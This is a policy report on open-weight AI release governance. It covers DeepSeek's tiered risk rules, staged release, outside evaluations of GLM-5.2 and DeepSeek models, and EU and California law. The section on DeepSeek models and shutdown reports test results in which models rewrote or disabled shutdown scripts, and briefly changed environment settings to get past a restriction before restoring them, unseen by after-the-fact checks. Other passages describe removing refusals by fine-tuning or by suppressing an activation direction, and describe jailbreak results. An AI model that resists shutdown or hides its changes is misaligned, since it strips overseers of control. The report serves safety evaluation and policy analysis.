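The model's hacking ability is the obstacle to publishing its weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that DeepSeek sets its red line for cyberattacks at 90 on the same scale. The model's score of 82 appears to leave a margin of eight points, but if the staff estimate that an attacker could raise the score to 87 by fine-tuning, the real margin is three. The committee has to decide whether that is enough. If it thinks so, DeepSeek records the margin and may publish the weights.

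If the committee refuses to allow publication of the weights, DeepSeek can still consider offering the model through its API, which would let customers use the model without downloading it. Service-level safeguards may make the remaining risk low enough to do this.

DeepSeek could also train a version that is worse at hacking. If the new version scores 70, it falls to L2 and no longer needs a documented margin. The lower level would be a mistake if a little fine-tuning could bring the score back to 82. DeepSeek needs to test for this before it assigns a level, but neither TechNode nor 刘 mentions DeepSeek fine-tuning a model to undo its safeguards. Testing a model without service-level safeguards leaves its trained refusals in place, so it shows only how an unaltered download behaves. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' test of Inkling went further.

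The levels also change as other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek keeps the original model private for a year, and by then the best open-weight model scores 85 in hacking and the frontier model scores 95. The original model still scores 82 but is now at L1, so DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment. This may be sensible if defenders have adapted to models that score 85.

But suppose another developer publishes a model that scores 95, which is past DeepSeek's red line of 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 92 would then be at L1, because a stronger model is already available. According to news accounts, DeepSeek requires red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. DeepSeek also says it won't release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. That rule could still block the model, depending on how seriously DeepSeek takes its ordinary assessment of L1 models.

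DeepSeek's policy therefore only partly answers the accumulation objection. The comparison with other models determines how closely DeepSeek examines a release, and the red line can stop the release. But the red line is fixed only if DeepSeek doesn't move it. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on the developing international discussion. Expert judgement is probably unavoidable in a field with so little data, but it can drift as people get used to more capable models.

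DeepSeek assigns levels by risk area, so its rules could also provide some evidence about its motives. Keeping a frontier model closed at L3 would prove little, because DeepSeek could also earn the most by selling access to that model. The imagined model would be a better test because it has little commercial value as a general assistant. If DeepSeek withheld it because of its hacking score, the decision would be hard to explain as a business choice.

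### What DeepSeek promises to publish

DeepSeek has to document the safety margin for an L3 model, but only in an internal record, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes as written and traceable. The record is still useful because staff have to state their reasons before the release, and investigators could later ask for it. But it doesn't let people who download the model check the margin.

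According to 程, DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. This is more than many Chinese developers do, but a model card can describe a model's size, languages and licence without including any safety results. The news accounts mention no promise to publish a model's level in each risk area, its test scores, the position of the red lines or the committee's decisions.

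DeepSeek has therefore made a rule about when it may publish weights, but only a limited rule about disclosure. Someone who sees new weights on Hugging Face won't know whether the model was at L1 in every area or the committee approved it at L3 with a narrow margin. If DeepSeek offers a model only through its API, outsiders won't know whether the model crossed a red line or was worth more as a paid service.

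In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the findings. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave neither the date nor the scope of the evaluation.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its report on 25 November 2026. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the report came out more than three months after the model was ready. A report this late can inform people who already use a model, but it can't inform the decision to publish the weights unless the company saw the results earlier.

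DeepSeek could disclose much more without helping attackers. It could put the level for each risk area in the model card and state roughly how large the margin was, while keeping the test questions and successful attack methods private.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Actualno reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities before DeepSeek published its policy. Reducing a model's dangerous abilities gives a developer another choice besides publishing a dangerous model or withholding it.

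How much protection it provides depends on the method, which Actualno doesn't describe. Refusal training would be easy to undo once the weights are downloaded, and filtering the training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Results from before and after adversarial fine-tuning would help settle the question.

Reducing a model's hacking ability can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in July because the closed ones refused to read the attackers' code. Open models could have the same problem if developers trained them to avoid anything resembling an attack, although careful training might make them less able to carry out attacks but still able to analyse them.

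Actualno's account of recent precautions does not mention Moonshot, though that is weak evidence that the company has taken none. Moonshot did release Kimi K3 in two stages. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, it launched the model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. For 11 days, people could use Kimi K3 but not download it from Moonshot.

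A delay makes a release safer only if the developer looks for problems and is prepared to stop. Moonshot could have watched for misuse during its delay and cancelled the upload, but it had already set a date, and it published before then. The Jamestown Foundation doesn't report any conditions for going ahead.

### Access in stages

Thinking Machines proposes that a company release a model in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence justifies at each point. The company would first offer the model through an API to a limited group, then open monitored access to everyone, and eventually publish the weights, but only if the results supported it.

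In the early stages, defenders could use a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had it. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview after the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Approved defenders could also fine-tune the model. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used a fine-tuned model to find and fix vulnerabilities.

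Approved safety researchers would get "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings. According to Thinking Machines, researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that suppressing a single direction in the model's internal activity could remove refusals, and that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. White-box access would allow some of this work before the weights became public.

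Fine-tuning through an API, as with Tinker, lets attackers do more with a model than they could through a chat service or ordinary API access, but less than they could with the published weights.

Releasing a model in stages has a further advantage over a single decision based on marginal risk, because it produces evidence of how people actually use the model, which no comparison of test scores can provide. But this evidence is biased, since someone who plans serious harm knows that the company is watching and can wait for the weights. Low misuse during a monitored stage might mean that the model is fairly safe, or that the most dangerous users have not started using it yet.

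Thinking Machines points out that if a stage lasts too long, defenders may spend it learning to deal with a model that better ones have already surpassed. If the stage is too short, they have no time to use what they learn. The company admits that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it does, two companies following the same plan could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

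DeepSeek considers staged release at L2 as one of several conditions. Thinking Machines relies mainly on stages to decide whether to publish weights. Both companies make the final decision themselves.

### A tiered rule for the whole industry

Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to depend less on individual companies. They also propose tiers, but would require developers to have credible evidence that they can mitigate a model's risks before publishing its weights. Developers would run the tests, while AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would assess models and help define the thresholds. Governments would turn the standards into policy and invest in defences.

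The think tank's proposal sets a different burden of proof from DeepSeek's rules. At L1, DeepSeek needs only an ordinary assessment if it can point to a stronger model that is already public. Özcan and colleagues expressly reject precedent, ideology and commercial pressure as reasons to publish.

The proposal concerns advanced models, which make up a small share of the more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. It does not call for the strictest requirements for every open model. Among the ten text models most downloaded from the site in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a tiny model and one near the frontier clearly need different tests.

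The demand for credible evidence of mitigation could be very strict. If it means that safeguards must survive tampering, almost no capable model would qualify, because attackers have broken the trained safeguards in every open model that Hossain and colleagues tested. A developer would instead have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that outside measures such as DNA screening can contain it. That requirement may be right for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but for a general programming model it might block a lot of useful software to prevent attacks that other tools already make possible.

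Shared thresholds would deal with accumulation better than ten separate company policies. In the earlier example, an outside evaluator that kept the limit at 150 would stop the ninth release, whoever made it. The ninth developer would not lose business to the tenth, provided the same rule bound them both. Writing in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for open-weight releases in any country or international body. They also pointed out that Meta had just published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, so outsiders could not check whether the framework had affected the decision.

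## What outsiders can check with weights and with a report

GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 have similar overall abilities, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. GPT-5.2 is closed-weight, but OpenAI's system card for it has sections on deception, cyber safety, and biological and chemical capabilities. The Chinese developer Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but CAISI found that the company had reported no benchmark results for the model's cyber abilities, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards.

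An outsider can experiment on GLM-5.2 in almost any way, but has little information about what Z.ai did before releasing it. OpenAI has told the public much more about its testing of GPT-5.2, but outsiders cannot verify much of what it reported.

### What researchers do with weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted the ways researchers use open-weight models. For each of eight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, it reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned the family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 without duplicates). The study then reviewed 203 papers that mentioned closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and 137 of them used those models.

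| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further training on large general datasets | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers did several of these things. In the papers on closed models, researchers almost always just sent the model prompts and studied its answers. Miller and colleagues found eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through an API, but they had to search for them specifically.

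The study left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the table doesn't show how common each use is in all open-model research. Most of the fine-tuning aimed to make models better at something, such as chemistry or Chinese. The study is good evidence that weights allow more kinds of research, but it doesn't show how many researchers use them to check safety. Most of the models it covered had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and far fewer university groups could do the same work on GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion.

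Weights let outsiders repeat a test on exactly the same model, which is especially useful for checking safety. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model once the company retires the old version.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. In one paper in the CSET sample, researchers edited individual layers of a model and found that even small changes to a particular one could produce unaligned answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers used a model's internal values to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. A chat service doesn't show users the internal process that produced an answer. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

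The third is fine-tuning a model to find abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, but Miller and colleagues found that these companies disclose little or nothing about the process, which limits the scientific value of the results.

### What weights leave out

None of the models in the CSET study came with its pretraining data. Outsiders can sometimes guess what a model was trained on, but the guesses are hard to confirm. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The weights alone probably can't show whether the researchers are right, because similar public data or training methods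 can also produce similar behaviour.

Weights also contain no record of the developer's testing. Someone who finds that GLM-5.2 helps with hacking can't tell from the weights whether Z.ai knew this and accepted the risk, or never checked. Weights don't reveal incidents inside a company either, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's network.

The weights also don't show how well a hosted service's filters and monitoring work. Outsiders can attack the service to see what gets through, but they may not be able to tell which safeguard stopped an attack.

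Outsiders can't learn from the weights why the developer thought the remaining risk was acceptable. A report can explain this, though many don't, and reports are hard to compare. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, criticises companies' self-assessments for lacking standardisation and independent verification.

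### GLM-5.2 through an API and from its weights

Several outside groups tested GLM-5.2 in the weeks after its release. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested it through Z.ai's API instead of downloading the weights. SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

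Any protections on Z.ai's servers hardly matter to this result, because a request that got through them would probably also succeed on a downloaded copy. A high refusal rate would have been much less informative about the weights.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. To check its setup, it first reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public benchmarks. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially for safeguards.

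The table shows some of its scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

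Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has never published, the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on questions from public benchmarks, or it may simply be worse at the kind of work PortBench tests. CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4, which did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's report. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards.

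To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI scales the results so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that 50% to about 91%. By this method, GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI calculated cyber ability separately because an overall figure could hide unusually strong hacking ability.

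CAISI's safeguard tests help explain SaferAI's result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step, without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to the step-by-step attack tasks, so the two evaluations don't necessarily conflict.

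Some of CAISI's findings were favourable to Z.ai. CAISI tried 31 public attacks that hide instructions in an AI agent's emails or documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. Buyers might well have wanted this information, but Z.ai had not published any such information itself.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 without added filters to American models with their usual hosted protections. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between a private copy and a commercial service, but it can't show which models have better refusal training. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although it could have used the weights to remove them. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

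Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes another test of a self-hosted copy of the model. GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks, including three that required several exploitation steps and a new approach after the first one failed. Irregular did not need to ask Z.ai for special access to run the test.

### How the UK measured the gap

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The two ends of that range come from two kinds of test.

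The shorter gap comes from 70 separate tasks. AISI rated 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier.

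The longer gap comes mainly from a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a less advanced Claude model of similar age. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a well-protected company.

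CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6. This makes the four-month figure more convincing than either result alone. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

It also reported that, at advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, but more attempts help only if the model can eventually get past the step where it usually stalls.

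### Two tests of DeepSeek models and shutdown

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, reported that a DeepSeek model sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies the model as V4.1 Flash-1017 and says that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on it.

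Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes the shutdown test, in which the model worked through a series of mathematics problems in a simulated Linux environment. It then received a warning that the next problem would trigger a script that ended its work. The model could accept this or edit the script to stay on.

After a warning alone, the model disabled the shutdown script in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in only 2.56%. The model usually obeyed a clear instruction, so most of the interference probably came from trying to finish its assigned mathematics. Fangcun's researchers said the result did not mean the model was consciously trying to avoid being switched off, but the interference is still a problem for anyone who needs to stop the model.

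Fangcun also found that, in some tests, the model temporarily changed its environment's settings to get around a restriction and then restored them. This could affect how companies monitor AI agents, because someone who checked only after the task ended might not have noticed the change.

DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or private access. Fangcun used the public API between 4 and 25 October. This version of the model came out on 17 October, so any testing before then presumably covered the older DeepSeek models in the comparison. The API made the test easy to run without DeepSeek's help, but others can repeat it through the API only while DeepSeek still offers the same version.

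Testing through the API also made the main doubt about the result harder to resolve. Fangcun said the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use. With the weights, researchers could look for internal activity linked to this recognition, try to suppress it and run the test again. This might not settle the question, but researchers limited to prompts have far fewer ways to investigate it.

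A month later, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reported similar behaviour in a larger model, V4 Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. The models and tests were different, so the similarity between this 40% and the earlier 39% means little. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 80% of the runs without added guardrails showed signs that the model knew it was in a test.

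Concordia's most useful comparison for open weights is between V4 Pro with and without guardrails, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points.

Concordia also found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. If DeepSeek had applied its December rules to this model and agreed with Concordia, it would have put the model at L1, its least strict level.

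### When the results arrive

Most of these tests came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. The full assessment includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the public version probably dates from that day or later.

The delay arises because outsiders can't test weights without permission until the company publishes them. If CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 could help someone build a biological weapon, it could have warned governments and hosting companies, but it could not have undone the release.

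A late result can still influence who adopts the model and how the developer trains the next version. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, so the lag is worth measuring even when nobody can reverse a release.

When a developer hosts a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, outsiders have time to test it before the weights are out, but they might not use that time. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only once the weights were public, so its test could not have informed Moonshot's decision to publish them.

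Closed-weight developers often arrange outside testing before launch, when they can still change the product in response to a bad result. AISI's early test of GPT-5.5, for example, gave OpenAI a chance to fix a jailbreak. But the developer decides who gets access, for how long and to which version. It may also influence what the testers publish, as OpenAI could with METR's review of gpt-oss.

Even CAISI's work on open weights depended partly on privileged access to closed models. To measure the full abilities of GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, CAISI used versions without the hosted safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. Miller and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to limit such access, including protecting their intellectual property and revenue.

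Open-weight developers can also arrange early tests, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety company, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* specifies that the testing took place before Tencent published the weights.

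Z.ai changed its approach after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners during the delay, then released it under the permissive MIT licence. CAISI needed more than two weeks for GLM-5.2, so the partners may have had time only for fairly narrow tests.

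Early testing by invited outsiders is more credible if the developer gives up control of the findings. Concordia says that DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and did not review, revise or veto the report. These are good terms, and the report contains results unfavorable to DeepSeek. Some conflict of interest remains, because Concordia also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei and presumably wants to keep them. If DeepSeek had accepted the same terms before it released the model, the public could have had an independent assessment while the release decision was still open.

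The table assumes unaltered weights and a detailed, honest report. "Both" means that the developer can give its answer in a report and people with the weights can check it.

| Safety question | Where outsiders can find an answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model itself refuse dangerous requests? | Both | The developer must report refusals without outside filters |
| What can the model do after someone removes its refusals? | Both | A stronger attacker may get more out of it |
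| Can other people reproduce the developer's scores? | Weights | They need the same settings and test questions |
| Does the model stay safe after a hospital fine-tunes it on its own data? | Weights | The hospital has to test its own version |
| Which internal activity accompanies a refusal or a lie? | Weights | Researchers can interpret only part of what they see |
| What did the developer remove from the training data? | Report | Outsiders usually can't inspect the data |
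| Which tests did the developer run before release? | Report | It may leave out tests that went badly |
| Were there serious incidents during training or testing? | Report | The company may not have noticed them |
| How well do the hosted service's filters and monitoring work? | Report | Outsiders can test the service but can't see all its safeguards |
| Why did the developer accept the remaining risk? | Report | The stated reason may not be the only one |
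| How many people misuse private copies? | Neither | Nobody can monitor every copy |
| Does the model contain a hidden backdoor? | Neither, with certainty | A test may never include the trigger |
| How dangerous will the model be with future training methods? | Neither | Current tests give only a lower bound |

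## What the law asks of weights and of documentation

The European Union now requires companies with the most capable models to tell a regulator how they tested those models and why they accepted the remaining risk. California requires large developers to publish some of this information.

Neither EU nor California law bans open weights. In the EU, publishing a smaller model's weights removes some paperwork. For the most capable models, publishing the weights removes very little paperwork and makes the release harder to justify. California's law treats open and closed models alike, while the US government's voluntary review reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

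### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists four duties. A company must:

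- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to regulators on request
- tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The first two duties don't apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A qualifying developer from outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions don't apply if the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

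An open-weight model can fail the licence condition. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model without paying the developer. In the Commission's view, a licence fails if it limits the model to research or makes users above a certain size sign a separate agreement, but it can include optional paid support and proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence should therefore qualify. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights too, but Moonshot's terms probably don't qualify because they can require large partners to share revenue.

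According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, lawmakers considered an open release already fairly transparent but recognised that it may reveal little about the training data, so they still required a copyright policy and a training summary. They could have made the same point about testing, because the exemption waives the technical documentation that would have given regulators a record of the developer's tests.

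### Two open models under the European rules

Suppose a company publishes two models under Apache 2.0. A common estimate of the calculations that training takes is

**6 × parameters × training tokens**

Processing each token takes about two calculations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count.

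The smaller model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. The larger one uses 50 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took 1.2 × 10²⁵. Both are general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is among the most capable, so only the larger one has systemic risk in the legal sense.

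| Duty in the EU | Smaller model, closed | Smaller model, open | Larger model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations, including adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
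| Reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

Publishing the smaller model's weights removes two documentation duties. The Act doesn't require companies to test models of this kind for dangerous capabilities, whether or not they publish the weights. Both documentation duties would return if the company changed the licence to make large businesses pay.

For the larger model, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will cross the threshold. The company may argue that the model isn't among the most capable, but if the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. These duties, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, include protection against cyberattacks and the evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports in the last two rows of the table. The Commission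 can also apply them to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

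People who download a model and fine-tune it rarely take on these duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, they become responsible as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. One pass over 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁶, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold, and a fine-tuning run of roughly that size can strip a model's safeguards. The person who strips them may break other laws, but the AI Act requires the original company to plan for the possibility.

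### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The Act describes the extra duties in general terms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a detailed but voluntary way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other means. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed only about five to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk.

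A company that has signed the Code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it puts the model on the European market. Uploading weights for download counts as putting a model on the market, as does offering it through an API. The report includes:

- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
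- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, and how the company ran the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to confidentiality

The random samples should make the report more trustworthy than one with hand-picked examples, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 card. Five samples is a small number, but the AI Office can ask for more.

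If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can let the company send the full report up to 15 business days late. The company still has to provide without delay its justification for the release. People could therefore download an open-weight model about three weeks before the regulator saw the test results.

The public may see much less than the regulator. Companies must publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard if published, and they don't need to publish a summary if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that met the Code's conditions. The regulator could learn the kind of internal threshold that OpenAI declined to share with METR, while people who download the weights might not.

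### How open weights affect the risk assessment

The larger model's developer has nearly the same formal duties whether or not it publishes the weights. But the Code requires safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The safety margin also has to allow for people getting around safeguards or switching them off. Because people can easily remove trained refusals, a developer that publishes weights would have to show that the risk is acceptable without those refusals.

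The Code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one safeguard. If the company later publishes them, it probably has to update its Model Report, because the Code requires an update when a model's use, or what people can do with it, changes materially. The Code doesn't list publishing weights as an example of such a change, so a company could dispute that an update is required. The Code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to unacceptable risk, but neither affects the copies people already have.

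Companies that sign the Code usually have to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the ordinary weights would give evaluators only the strongest version, though they could remove the refusals themselves. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This would give evaluators more freedom than METR had in its review of gpt-oss, because OpenAI had to approve METR's text.

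Publishing a model's weights ends one duty under the Code, the duty to protect them from theft. Deleting the weights also ends it. A company is also exempt if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. One company's release can therefore end another company's duty to guard a weaker model, which makes sense if a thief could download a better one instead.

Elsewhere, the Code limits the marginal-risk argument more strictly. A company can skip some steps if its model poses no materially greater risk than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment since then. The company must also know enough about the reference model to carry out a full risk assessment of it. The weights alone wouldn't provide enough information about a competitor's model, so an open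 model released with little documentation would usually make a poor reference.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the European one, so even the larger imagined model falls well below it.

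A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Uploading weights therefore counts as deployment, as does opening an API, and the reporting duties have no exception for open models. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model doesn't count, so a company can arrange outside tests before it has to publish the report.

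The report's required contents depend on the company's revenue. Every frontier developer must give a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A start-up below that threshold could publish the weights of an extremely capable model and comply with a report that includes no safety tests.

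A system card or model card can serve as the report. If the required summaries are ready at launch, large companies can publish a longer evaluation later, as Meta has promised to do for Muse Wonder. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and explain why.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

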